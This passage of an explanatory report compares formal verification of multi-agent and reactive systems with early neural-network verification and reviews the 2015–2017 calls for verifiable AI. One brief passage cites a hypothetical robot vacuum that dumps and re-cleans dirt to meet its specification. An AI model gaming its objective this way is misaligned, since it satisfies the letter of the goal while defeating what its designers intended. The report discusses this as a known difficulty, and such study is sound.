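# Formal verification of neural networks compared with verification of multi-agent and reactive systems

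## How are reactive and multi-agent systems verified?

Formal verification uses mathematics, or an exhaustive search by computer, to prove that a system meets a precisely stated property or to find a case in which it does not. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and flight-control systems, where tests can miss a rare fault. Much of the theory concerns reactive systems, such as controllers and protocols, which keep responding to their surroundings, so their correctness depends on how they behave over time. Later research extended the theory to multi-agent systems, in which several components each observe, decide and act, with their own information and possibly their own goals.

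As late as June 2017, *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) reported that researchers could verify agents written as programs or finite-state models, often against quite elaborate properties, but with few exceptions had no method for systems built on neural networks. This report covers the older methods first because the newer ones borrow their vocabulary and much of their idea of what counts as a proof.

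### The question and its possible answers

A verification problem has three inputs: a system, an environment model and a specification. The system may be a program, a circuit or a controller. The environment model describes the world in which the system runs, including the signals that can reach it and how other machines or people around it may behave. The specification states, in a formal language, the property that the system must satisfy. The problem is to determine whether $M \models \varphi$ ("$M$ satisfies $\varphi$"), where $M$ is the system together with its environment and $\varphi$ is the specification.

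Verification can return either a proof or a counterexample. A proof shows that every behaviour the system can have in the given environment meets the specification. A counterexample is one concrete behaviour that breaks the specification, and an engineer can follow it to see how the fault arises.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every query within its scope. A tool that answers "don't know" to every query is sound but not complete. A tool that reports a proof after a thousand random runs without a fault is unsound, even if it is usually right.

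Every proof also depends on the environment model, and it no longer applies if the world does something that the model rules out. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides on trusting robots, Fisher and Dennis say they can guarantee properties of the agent's software but not of the environment.

### Two trains and a light

The most widely used automatic method is model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual model as a directed graph. Its points are states, its arrows are steps from one state to the next, and each path through it is one possible run of the system.

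Take a single-track tunnel and two trains. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel. A controller shows one light, red or green. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ global states, where a global state fixes the condition of every component at once. One train moves at a time, under these rules:

- A train that is away may start waiting at any moment.
- A waiting train may enter the tunnel only on green, and its entry turns the light red.
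- A train that leaves the tunnel is away again, and its exit turns the light green.

The property to prove is that the two trains are never both in the tunnel. In temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what happens over time, this is written $\mathsf{AG}\,\neg(\mathit{tunnel}_1 \wedge \mathit{tunnel}_2)$, which means that on all paths (A), at every point (G), trains 1 and 2 are not both inside. To decide whether the property holds, a checker starts from the initial state, adds every state one move away, then every state one move from those, and stops when a round adds no new states.

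| Moves from the start | States that appear for the first time (train 1, train 2, light) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (away, away, green) |
| 1 | (waiting, away, green), (away, waiting, green) |
| 2 | (waiting, waiting, green), (tunnel, away, red), (away, tunnel, red) |
| 3 | (tunnel, waiting, red), (waiting, tunnel, red) |
| 4 | none |

The search ends after reaching 8 of the 18 states. Neither of the two states with both trains inside is among them, so the property holds for runs of any length. No number of finite test runs could have established this, because the railway operates indefinitely.

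Suppose a designer forgets to make the light turn red as soon as a train enters. Train 1 waits, train 2 waits, train 1 enters on green, and train 2 enters before the light changes. The checker reaches this bad state after four moves and prints the path.

Some properties require that something good eventually happens, and a list of reachable states is not enough to check them. For example, "every waiting train eventually enters" is false even in the correct version, because train 1 can loop forever through arriving, entering and leaving while train 2 waits. Fisher and Dennis explain that a checker finds such loops by building a small automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the property, and exploring it alongside the system. The property fails if the automaton accepts any run of the system.

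If the loop results from poor rules, the designer can change them, for example by giving each train a separate green light so that the controller can alternate. If the loop would never occur in the real world, the designer can instead add a fairness condition, which discards runs where a stated event does not keep recurring. The proof then relies on an additional assumption about the environment.

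### What a train knows and what a controller can enforce

Some questions about multi-agent systems cannot be expressed in temporal logic alone. Epistemic logic adds an operator $K_i$, for "agent $i$ knows that". In this technical sense, which does not require a mind, agent $i$ knows a fact in a given state if the fact holds in every reachable state where the agent's local state is the same. For example, a train's local state could be just its position.

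To check whether a train in the tunnel knows that the other is not, the checker first collects the reachable states in which train 2 is in the tunnel. There are two, one with train 1 away and one with train 1 waiting. It then adds every reachable state that train 1 cannot tell apart from these, which gives all six states in which train 1 is away or waiting. In the remaining two states, train 1 knows that train 2 is not in the tunnel. These are the two states in which train 1 is in the tunnel, so the answer is yes. The same calculation shows that a waiting train never knows whether the tunnel is free, at least if it observes only its own position and not the light.

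An agent can also know what another agent knows. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) illustrates this with a sender that transmits one bit over a channel that may lose messages. The paper's checker confirms that once the sender has received an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. It also confirms that the bit never becomes common knowledge, since an unreliable channel cannot produce a state where both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

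Strategic logic describes what agents can bring about. The formula $\langle\langle \mathit{controller} \rangle\rangle\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{tunnel}_1 \wedge \mathit{tunnel}_2)$ means that the controller can act in a way that ensures the trains are never both in the tunnel, whatever the trains do. Suppose the controller no longer follows fixed rules for the light and can set either colour after each step, whether a train has moved or all have stood still. The checker starts with the 16 states in which the trains are not both in the tunnel. It then removes any state from which the trains can leave this set whatever the controller does next. These are the two states in which one train is inside, the other is waiting, and the light is green. From any of the remaining 14 states, the controller can keep the system within those 14. The initial state is one of them, so the formula is true.

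The formula also holds if the controller shows red forever, because this keeps the trains apart. The formula does not require any train to get through, and a checker tests only the formula it is given.

Strategic questions become harder when agents have partial information, because a usable strategy must choose the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. Lomuscio and colleagues call such strategies uniform, and their tool can be restricted to them. Gutierrez and colleagues consider agents that each pursue a goal rationally. Many runs of the model will then never happen, and the designer may care only about those that can arise in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Their tool, EVE, checks whether a temporal property holds on some or all of these runs.

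### State explosion

With $n$ trains, the railway has $2 \times 3^n$ global states. Ten trains give 118,098 states and twenty give about 7 billion, although the description grows only by ten more copies of the same train. This exponential growth of the number of global states with the number of components is called state explosion, and most research on model checking has looked for ways to handle it.

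**Symbolic representation.** Instead of listing states one by one, a checker can write each state as a string of bits and describe a whole set of states by a Boolean formula over those bits. Twenty trains need 41 bits, two for each train and one for the light. The usual data structure is the ordered binary decision diagram, a decision tree with identical branches merged and redundant tests removed. In a small example from Lomuscio and colleagues, a full tree of 15 nodes shrinks to 5. The search for reachable states then proceeds as before, except that each round computes the successors of an entire set in one operation. The method suits the railway because only about 11.5 million of its 7 billion states are reachable, and they follow a simple pattern (the light is green and the tunnel empty, or the light is red and one train is inside). A diagram that tests the trains in order therefore grows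 only in proportion to their number.

Not every system has such a convenient pattern. Lomuscio and colleagues timed their checker on two logic puzzles. In the first, children must work out whether they have mud on their foreheads. Checking it took 13 to 17 minutes with 120 children and 615 Boolean variables. In the second, prisoners communicate through a single light switch. Checking it took 100 to 145 minutes with only 25 prisoners and 196 variables. The time also depends on the order in which the diagram tests its variables, and no single order was best in every case. So the state counts people quote for these tools ($10^{25}$ and beyond for model checking in general, according to Lomuscio and colleagues) are a poor guide to whether a new system will be tractable.

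**Abstraction** is another remedy. It checks a coarser model that contains every behaviour of the original and perhaps some extra ones. For the railway, the coarse model ignores which train is which and whether a train outside is away or waiting. It records only the colour of the light and whether the tunnel holds no train, one, or more than one, which leaves six states. When a train enters, the model moves from "none, green" to "one, red", and from there it can only move back. It can never reach "more than one", so neither can the original. If the coarse model does contain a bad run, that run may be one of the extras, and the result is inconclusive until someone refines the model.

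Assume-guarantee reasoning verifies one component against an assumption about all the others, for instance that the light keeps alternating between red and green, and separately verifies that the others meet the assumption. Neither check builds the full product of all components. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, tried this on a model of voters under pressure from a coercer. Each voter chooses between two candidates and decides whether to reveal the vote, and the coercer then decides whether to punish the voter. With a time limit of two hours, they checked whether the first voter has a strategy that guarantees a certain relation between her vote and her punishment.

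| Voters | States, whole system | States, assume-guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 161 |
| 3 | 12,200 | 1,127 |
| 4 | 279,000 | 7,889 |
| 5 | 6.43 million (no answer in time) | 55,200 |
| 6 | no answer in time | 386,000 |
| 7 | no answer in time | no answer in time |

So the method made it possible to verify a model with two more voters. That is a modest gain for a hundredfold cut in the number of states, and it is typical when the number of states grows exponentially.

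*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023), a later paper by the same authors, examines what decomposition can miss. Its example is a railway with two trains and a controller that has a separate green light for each. By taking turns, the trains can each visit the tunnel infinitely often, but neither can guarantee its own visits alone, since its light may never turn green again. A rule that derives joint abilities only from individual ones is therefore sound but incomplete, because it cannot prove that the trains have this joint strategy. A second rule, which allows agents to be taken in groups, is complete, but in the worst case the only workable group is the whole coalition, and decomposition saves nothing. According to the paper, the main difficulty is still finding good assumptions, which people do by hand.

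**Parameterised verification** aims to prove that a property holds for any number of agents, since designers often do not know how many there will be. No algorithm can do this in every case, but some restricted classes of system have a cutoff, a number of agents such that a property true for that many is true for all larger numbers. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) proves that for one class of identical agents, the cutoff equals the number of different agents mentioned in the formula that states the property. The result excludes the "next step" operator of temporal logic, because a formula can use it to count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable again.

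One example is a set of robots, each moving along its own track with a position sensor that may be off by one. A robot halts when its sensor shows 3 or more, and should come to rest in the goal region, between positions 2 and 4. The property "No robot leaves the goal region after entering it" involves one robot, so a check with one robot proves it for any number. "A robot that has halted knows that every other robot is in the goal region" involves two, and a check with two robots proves that as well. "A robot that has halted knows that every other robot has halted" is false, since the sensors may give different readings. The check with two robots took under a tenth of a second. The ordinary checker, given 90 robots, had not finished building the model after an hour, and a proof for 90 robots would not have applied to 91.

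The railway does not fit a scheme where agents interact only by all moving together, because one train's entry must block the others. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) handles such a case, with any number of ordinary trains, any number of priority trains and one controller. It uses SMT solvers, programs that check whether logical formulas involving arithmetic and other theories can be satisfied.

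### The tools

MCMAS, first released in 2003, is the reference tool for much of this work. The user describes each agent by its local states, its actions, a protocol that lists which actions are available in each local state, and an evolution rule that gives the next local state. The user describes the environment in the same format, as one more agent. According to the survey *Logic Column 19* (2007), the tool builds decision diagrams for the transitions and the reachable states, computes the set of states that satisfy the formula, and checks whether the initial state is in that set. It uses this procedure for temporal, epistemic and strategic formulas. *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* lists variants that researchers at Imperial College London have since built, including MCMAS-P for an unbounded number of agents and MCMAS-OP for open systems, which agents may join or leave.

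MCK, from the University of New South Wales, is a testbed for different definitions of knowledge. An agent's knowledge may depend only on what it observes now, on that plus a clock, or on everything it has observed so far. In *MCK*, the tool's original description, Gammie and van der Meyden treat knowledge as a dimension separate from behaviour that captures how information flows. These tools are therefore of interest for security, where a protocol can do everything it should and still leak a secret.

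A third checker, Verics, explores runs only up to a bounded length and passes the result to a solver for propositional logic, which can find a fault quickly without building the whole state space. Lomuscio and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. They also compared MCMAS with MCK on a protocol that lets a group of diners learn whether one of them paid the bill without learning who. MCMAS verified the privacy of 60 diners in about 14 seconds, while MCK needed over 13 hours for 20. The developers of MCMAS ran this comparison on a single protocol, so it is better evidence of how widely results can vary than of a general ranking.

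These tools check a model that someone must write or generate from the code, whereas agent-program checkers work on the program itself. Fisher and Dennis describe AJPF, which extends a checker for Java programs. A modified Java virtual machine runs the agent's code, records every point where execution could have taken a different path, and backtracks until it has explored all the alternatives. Meanwhile, a monitor checks for violations of the specified properties, which can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. One of their examples is an agent that pilots an unmanned aircraft, using 36 plans to taxi, take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land. They checked it against formal versions of the rules of the air, such as the rule that an aircraft near an aerodrome makes its turns to the left unless told otherwise.

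Such checks take minutes or hours, while a model checker takes seconds. Fisher and Dennis deliberately verify only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true or whether the manoeuvre succeeds. They mostly rely on testing for the low-level control that turns decisions into movement.

Researchers in a European project modelled a software procurement in which a client company orders hardware and software from several providers, may change the design a number of times, and can claim penalties from parties that depart from the contract. They wrote a compiler from WS-BPEL, an industrial language for combining web services, into the input language of MCMAS. The model had about a million reachable states. They used MCMAS to confirm properties including that, as long as the client has not broken the contract, it knows that either the system is correctly installed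 or some penalty will apply. Each check took a few seconds, and Lomuscio and colleagues report no difficulty with other business scenarios of up to $10^{12}$ states.

Researchers still develop new languages for modeling multi-agent systems. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) introduces a notation for communicating processes that represents what each agent knows, and an algorithm for checking properties expressed in a logic of knowledge and strategy. Checking properties in the richer logics still takes a lot of computation.

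### Networks and test sets

In all these cases somebody wrote down the rule by which an agent acts, whereas in a neural network the rule is a large table of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. The simplest kind of network, and the subject of most verification research, is the feed-forward ReLU network, which applies a series of layers in order, with no loops. Each layer takes a vector of numbers $x$ from the previous layer and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants called biases, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. For example, a single unit with weights 3 and −1 and bias −2 turns the inputs (1, 2) into $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$ and outputs 0, while the inputs (2, 2) give $6 - 2 - 2 = 2$ and the unit outputs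 2.

Developers normally judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. Lomuscio and Maganti object that such checks are probabilistic and therefore incomplete. They are right, but a test set can still bound the error rate. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples drawn at random from some source, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on further examples from that source is below about 0.03%. A proof that a particular bad output is impossible does not bound the rate of other errors.

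The test leaves open how inputs from a different source, or any particular input that nobody tried, would be handled. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has about $10^{1888}$ possible values. For inputs from the original source, a fault that affects one in a million would still have a 99% chance of escaping a test of 10,000 examples. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second on inputs from that source would encounter the fault about every three hours.

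## What did the calls for verifiable AI circulating in 2017 ask for?

In June 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti wrote that "recent public calls" for "responsible" and "verifiable AI" had added to the interest in proofs about AI systems. The one document they cite for this, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark), dates back to 2015. Four other groups made related requests between July 2016 and October 2017, including a US defence agency with funding available.

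### The research priorities of 2015

Russell is a computer scientist, Dewey studied machine superintelligence at Oxford, and Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on beneficial AI. They wrote for AI researchers, with input from attendees of a 2015 conference, and their text was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The signatures are weak evidence of demand for verification in particular, because the text's priorities also include unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy and legal liability.

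Russell and colleagues' model of success is seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked in full against a formal specification. They want AI systems to run on such software, but they also want proofs about the design of the AI system itself. They think this is most promising when an agent consists of separate modules, such as a predictive model, a policy and a learning element, so that engineers can combine guarantees about the modules into a guarantee about the whole. This is close to the assume-guarantee reasoning that multi-agent researchers use. They concede that nobody has the formal "algebra" needed to define and compare such designs.

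They see two difficulties that ordinary software does not have. One is that a robot's designer only partly knows the environment it will operate in. They suggest proving that the system acts correctly given the information it has, which is how Fisher and Dennis verify their autonomous aircraft pilot.

The other difficulty is learning. Learning theory does offer guarantees, in the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$", but Russell and colleagues object that these mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and require far too many examples. A textbook bound shows the scale of the problem. If a learner picks, out of $H$ possible rules, one that fits all $n$ of its training examples, the guarantee holds when

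$$n \geq \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A million weights of 32 bits each allow $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so establishing an error rate of 1% would take about 2.2 billion examples. Assessing a network after training takes far fewer, because the test examples did not influence the choice of weights.

Russell and colleagues cite some earlier work on verifying neural networks, but they add that much remains to be done before anyone can be confident that a learning agent will learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic contexts.

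The calls also explain why a proof might not be enough. The environment model may be wrong, as with any proof, but the specification may be wrong too. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, forever. This behavior would pass verification because it meets the specification. No one can prove that a specification is the right one, since "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

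For the longer term, Russell and colleagues ask for research on verifying systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times. They point to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as an obstacle. Under this theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in such a system cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor reasoning in the same system will be reliable. They leave open whether researchers can get around this.

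### A map of the gaps

Richard Mallah drew up the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* as input for a brainstorming session at the Beneficial AI 2017 meeting, and last edited it on 2 January 2017. It catalogues research topics, and its verification chapter draws heavily on Russell and colleagues and on the 2016 version of a paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (described below), so the three documents are not independent of one another.

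Mallah explains more clearly than Russell and colleagues what a proof about a learning system would have to cover. He says it must cover the learned model as well as the implementation of the training algorithm, because the data largely determine the system's behaviour. He expects that each type of learning algorithm may need separate treatment. He also says that verifiers must account for changes to the learner as new data arrive, a challenge he calls "underexplored", as he does the verification of whole AI systems.

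For whole systems, he recommends writing contracts between software components, so that engineers can verify one component at a time, and untangling data dependencies that would make any proof meaningless. For reinforcement learners, he points to partial programs, in which the designer writes the structure of the behaviour and the learner fills in the open choices. A verifier can then rely on the written part whatever the learner does.

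Mallah thinks ordinary software tests are useful for catching some typical failures, but he does not think they can provide assurance for AI agents. He also wants verification to be easier to use. He argues that model checkers cannot handle systems as large as theorem provers can, and that theorem provers produce unwieldy proofs for software of practical size.

### Why more tests would not do

Goodfellow and Papernot wrote the June 2017 blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* for people who build machine-learning systems. They were concerned about adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them.

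The calls for verifiable AI distinguish testing from verification, and naturally occurring inputs from any input an attacker might send. They argue that testing on natural inputs is enough for traditional applications, but that security requires verification on unusual inputs. A test that finds $n$ failures shows that at least $n$ inputs cause failure, but a defender needs to know that at most $n$ do. A network may withstand a fast method of generating adversarial examples but fail against a slower one. The statistical bound from passing 10,000 tests doesn't help, because it assumes that inputs are drawn at random, not chosen by an attacker.

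The verifiers of the time proved only local robustness, meaning that no change of at most a stated size to one given input alters the network's decision. Goodfellow and Papernot see two problems with this. First, nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the decision should stay constant, and proofs for a thousand photographs of buses imply nothing about the next one. Second, the size of the permitted change is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep it small so that people will agree that the correct answer stays the same, but the true region of bus photographs is presumably larger and irregular in shape.

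They ask researchers first to define the set of legal inputs, meaning all those that the model ought to classify correctly, and then to find ways to guarantee correct predictions on the whole set. This is much more than a faster check of local robustness. They are not sure it is possible, since no model may ever be both fully robust and accurate. If it is not, they suggest partial verification by methods closer to testing, such as fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to try to make it fail.

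The post is less careful about CleverHans, its own library of standard attacks and defences. The post says that if a defence achieves high accuracy against one of these attacks, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By the post's own argument, this result shows only that the attack did not break the defence.

### A programme with a budget

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti cannot have had it in mind in June, but it belongs with the other calls because it asked companies and research groups for much the same things and offered funding for them. One possible use was in unmanned aircraft that share controlled airspace with passenger planes (*DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017).

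DARPA (2017) said that existing methods of assurance assume a system does not learn or evolve after deployment. The agency also rejected relying on road or flight trials to show that an autonomous system is at least as safe as one with a human operator. In *Assured Autonomy*, his slides for prospective bidders, programme manager Neema (2017) cited an estimate that such testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. According to Neema, engineers can provide safety assurance for electronic brakes that a driver operates, but not for brakes that act automatically to avoid a collision, using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that adapts as it learns.

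DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page calls the goal "continual assurance". Engineers would give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it while the system operates. The work had four parts:

- Tools for designing and verifying systems with learned components, including formal verification, simulation that provokes unexpected behaviour, and better test coverage.
- Learning algorithms that respect safety constraints, and monitors that enforce those constraints or detect when conditions drift away from the training data.
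- Assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a safety claim, in a form that software can re-evaluate during operation.
- Vehicles and simulators on which to try all this, for example an unmanned ship that must follow the rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

Neema also gave numerical targets for the three phases between 2018 and 2022, though he labelled them as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own.

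| Measure | State in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of a verifiable system | 10 or more, no learned components | 20, with 1–2 learned components | 40, with 2–4 | 100, with 4–6 |
| Overhead of monitoring | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth of that | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The last figure would leave between 10 and 100 physical trials. A hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Almost all the assurance would have to come from proofs, simulation and monitors, and would be only as reliable as the models they are based on.

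### Five challenges, five principles

The most systematic call came from researchers in formal methods. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in response to a request for white papers for a workshop on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University. They published a second version in October 2017 and revised it in 2020 and 2022. The paper calls for AI systems with "strong, ideally provable" assurances of correctness against mathematically specified requirements. Its list of five challenges was already in place in 2017. The 2020 version illustrates them with an automatic emergency braking system much like Neema's, in which a neural network detects obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes.

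**Environment modelling.** Designers cannot list every relevant feature of a road, let alone predict what the people on it will do. A model checker usually handles such unknowns by allowing the environment to do anything that nobody has ruled out, just as the trains in the tunnel example could arrive at any time. On a road this produces many useless counterexamples, because if other cars may do anything, one of them can always cause a crash that braking could not prevent.

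Seshia and colleagues propose probabilistic models that draw on data and represent the uncertainty in their estimates. They also propose "introspective" modelling, which means working out from the system itself the assumptions it depends on. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that reacts in half a second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs $20 \times 0.5 + 20^2/(2 \times 8) = 35$ metres to stop. A proof that it stops in time therefore assumes that the road has enough grip. On a wet road that allows half that braking, the distance is 60 metres, and a monitor that estimates the grip could warn that the proof no longer applies.

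**Specification** is hard because nobody can formally define a pedestrian, so nobody can state exactly what a pedestrian detector should do. The proposed remedy is to specify the whole system first (the car keeps a safe distance) and then derive what the network must do from that. In the example, the network must detect a stationary obstacle before the car comes within 35 metres of it. This makes the requirement more precise, but someone still has to say which images contain an obstacle.

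Formal methods and machine learning also specify correct behaviour differently. A formal specification is either true or false of a given behaviour, while machine-learning developers work with costs and rewards, and often have only labelled examples of what is correct. Seshia and colleagues suggest both specification languages that combine the two styles and specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a formal property from data.

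**Modelling systems that learn.** In older applications, the system was a known program or circuit, and the main work was to simplify it. In the braking example, by contrast, each camera image has 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, or 1.8 million numbers, and the networks have up to 60 million parameters. Some systems also go on learning, so a verifier must either allow for future changes or repeat its work as they happen. The proposed approach is to develop abstractions of learned components, have learners explain their predictions, and analyse meaningful changes to the scene, such as the colours of cars or the time of day. A search over such changes has far fewer dimensions than a search over pixels, and an engineer can understand the counterexamples, but the results cover only scenes that the simulator can draw.

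**Computational engines**, the solvers and search algorithms behind verification tools, need to answer new kinds of question, such as how likely a failure is or how large a safety margin remains. They also need to generate realistic training and test data. The favoured approach to generating this data is randomised formal methods. One such method produces random examples that must always satisfy some rules, usually resemble real data, and be sufficiently varied.

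The 2017 calls for verifiable AI acknowledged the limits of verification. Even for quite simple systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, no algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable. Researchers must therefore find narrower classes of problem that they can solve, or accept methods that are incomplete or unsound. One such method is falsification, which treats the search for a violation as an optimisation problem and looks for the run that comes closest to breaking the specification.

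The 2020 version adds compositional reasoning as a requirement for large systems. It also explains that assume-guarantee methods do not carry over easily because they need a specification for each component, and a perception component may not have one.

**Correct-by-construction design** would build the system to meet its specification. In one approach, a learner proposes a component, a falsifier looks for a violation, and the learner uses any counterexample to try again. Seshia and colleagues doubt that correct-by-construction design can produce guaranteed systems in areas like autonomous driving. They want to combine it with protection during operation, such as a simple, verified backup controller that takes over when the complex one is about to do something unsafe.

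The 2022 version keeps the five challenges but gives three principles for each and shows how they depend on one another. Protection during operation, for example, depends on an environment model whose assumptions a monitor can check. The paper also reports progress, including two open-source tools that its team built and used on industrial-scale driving and aerospace systems. Verifiers for the robustness of neural networks had become more efficient by then, but most still considered small changes to pixels rather than meaningful changes to a scene. Nobody had yet achieved provably safe deep reinforcement learning from sensor input to action.

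### Where the calls disagree

Goodfellow and Papernot want guarantees about a single classifier. Russell and colleagues, and later Mallah, hope to verify components and then combine the results. Seshia and colleagues start with the whole system because they doubt that a perception network has its own specification. A later proof about a network could therefore provide the kind of guarantee Goodfellow and Papernot want without establishing whether a car that uses the network is safe.

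The calls also differ on what counts as verification. Goodfellow and Papernot use the word for any compelling argument that a system will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances, and treat testing as a fallback. Seshia and colleagues count any technique, including simulation, as a formal method if it uses a formal specification. DARPA was willing to pay for proofs, simulation and monitors. By the definition used in this report, a falsifier settles whether a system meets its specification only if it finds a violation.

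These calls barely cover multi-agent verification. Mallah's list of verification topics has no entry for multi-agent systems, and Seshia and colleagues treat other drivers and robots as part of the environment. Another research community posed the questions that MCMAS and similar tools are used to answer, about what agents know and what they can achieve together.

| Request | Who made it |
|---|---|
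| Prove properties of the learned component, not only of the training code | Mallah; Goodfellow and Papernot; Neema |
| Cover all legal inputs, not only small regions around chosen ones | Goodfellow and Papernot |
| Find usable specifications for tasks such as perception | Seshia and colleagues |
| Give guarantees when designers know the environment only in part | Russell and colleagues; Seshia and colleagues |
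| Combine guarantees about components into one about the whole system | Russell and colleagues; Mallah; Neema; Seshia and colleagues (2020) |
| Cover systems that keep learning after deployment | Mallah; Neema; Seshia and colleagues |
| Verify much larger systems | Neema; Seshia and colleagues |
| Train or build systems to meet a specification from the start | Neema; Seshia and colleagues |
| Check a proof's assumptions during operation | Neema; Seshia and colleagues |
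| Verify systems that modify themselves | Russell and colleagues; Mallah |

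## How were the first neural networks verified, up to 2017?

In June 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti wrote that, with a few exceptions, there was no methodology for verifying neural systems. But by then at least three other groups had built tools that could prove some properties of a trained network.

### Four criteria and a robot arm

Safety engineers described the problem long before anyone had a tool for it. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, noted "a complete absence of analytical certification methods" for networks. For this reason, they observed, networks in safety-critical settings did little more than give advice. They proposed four criteria for an acceptably safe network:

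- It computes the intended function, or at least a part of it whose hazards engineers have identified and dealt with.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It never produces a hazardous output.

They suggested kinds of argument for each criterion but no procedure for checking any of them. Their later work avoided this difficulty by changing the network. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) defines a restricted type of network whose behaviour people can describe in meaningful expressions, so that engineers can argue for its safety analytically.

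Other researchers tried to apply the older methods to neural networks. In *Symbolic Encoding of Neural Networks using Communicating Automata*, Su, Bowman and Wyble translated networks into a kind of model already used for reactive systems, aiming to verify neural controllers.

A computer can be used to check the criterion about hazardous outputs once someone specifies which outputs are hazardous and which inputs are possible. Pulina and Tacchella did this in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) for a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. They had trained the network on 141 examples, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They wanted to prove that no allowed combination of angles would make it predict a position outside a given range.

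The hidden units of this network used the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU. No algorithm can decide every question about such functions exactly, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most $p/4$ over an interval of width $p$, and a box of that height contains that part of the curve. The boxes are an abstraction, like the coarse model of the railway, so a proof about them also holds for the real network. If the solver finds a violation, the tool runs the real network on the same input. If the real output is within range, the violation was a false alarm caused by the boxes being too loose, so the tool narrows them and tries again.

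The tool took 7 seconds and 12 rounds of narrowing to show that the network could make predictions beyond ±0.55 metres, more than 20 centimetres outside anything in its training data. It proved a limit of ±0.575 metres in 6 seconds and 11 rounds, and one of ±0.6 metres in under a second and one round. Verification is hardest close to the true limit, where even a little slack in the approximation can change the result. Pulina and Tacchella also added the false alarms to the training data, and report that the retrained networks were safer.

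*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey, dates the field from the 2010 paper *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, which it calls a "seminal contribution". The method worked only on tiny networks. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put the limit at three hidden neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put it at 10 to 20 in a single layer, counting a 2012 follow-up as well. Little other work appeared between the 2010 paper and these two. A blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), describes a September 2016 search of the software-verification literature for recent work on neural networks, in which the first relevant result was the 2010 paper.

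The June 2017 claim is therefore fair if we keep its hedge and take "methodology" to mean something that works on networks of practical size. The exceptions Lomuscio and Maganti list include Kurd and Kelly, Huang and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, and a 2016 method by Bastani and colleagues for finding adversarial inputs. But they leave out Pulina and Tacchella, who had asked almost the same question seven years earlier.

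### One binary variable per ReLU

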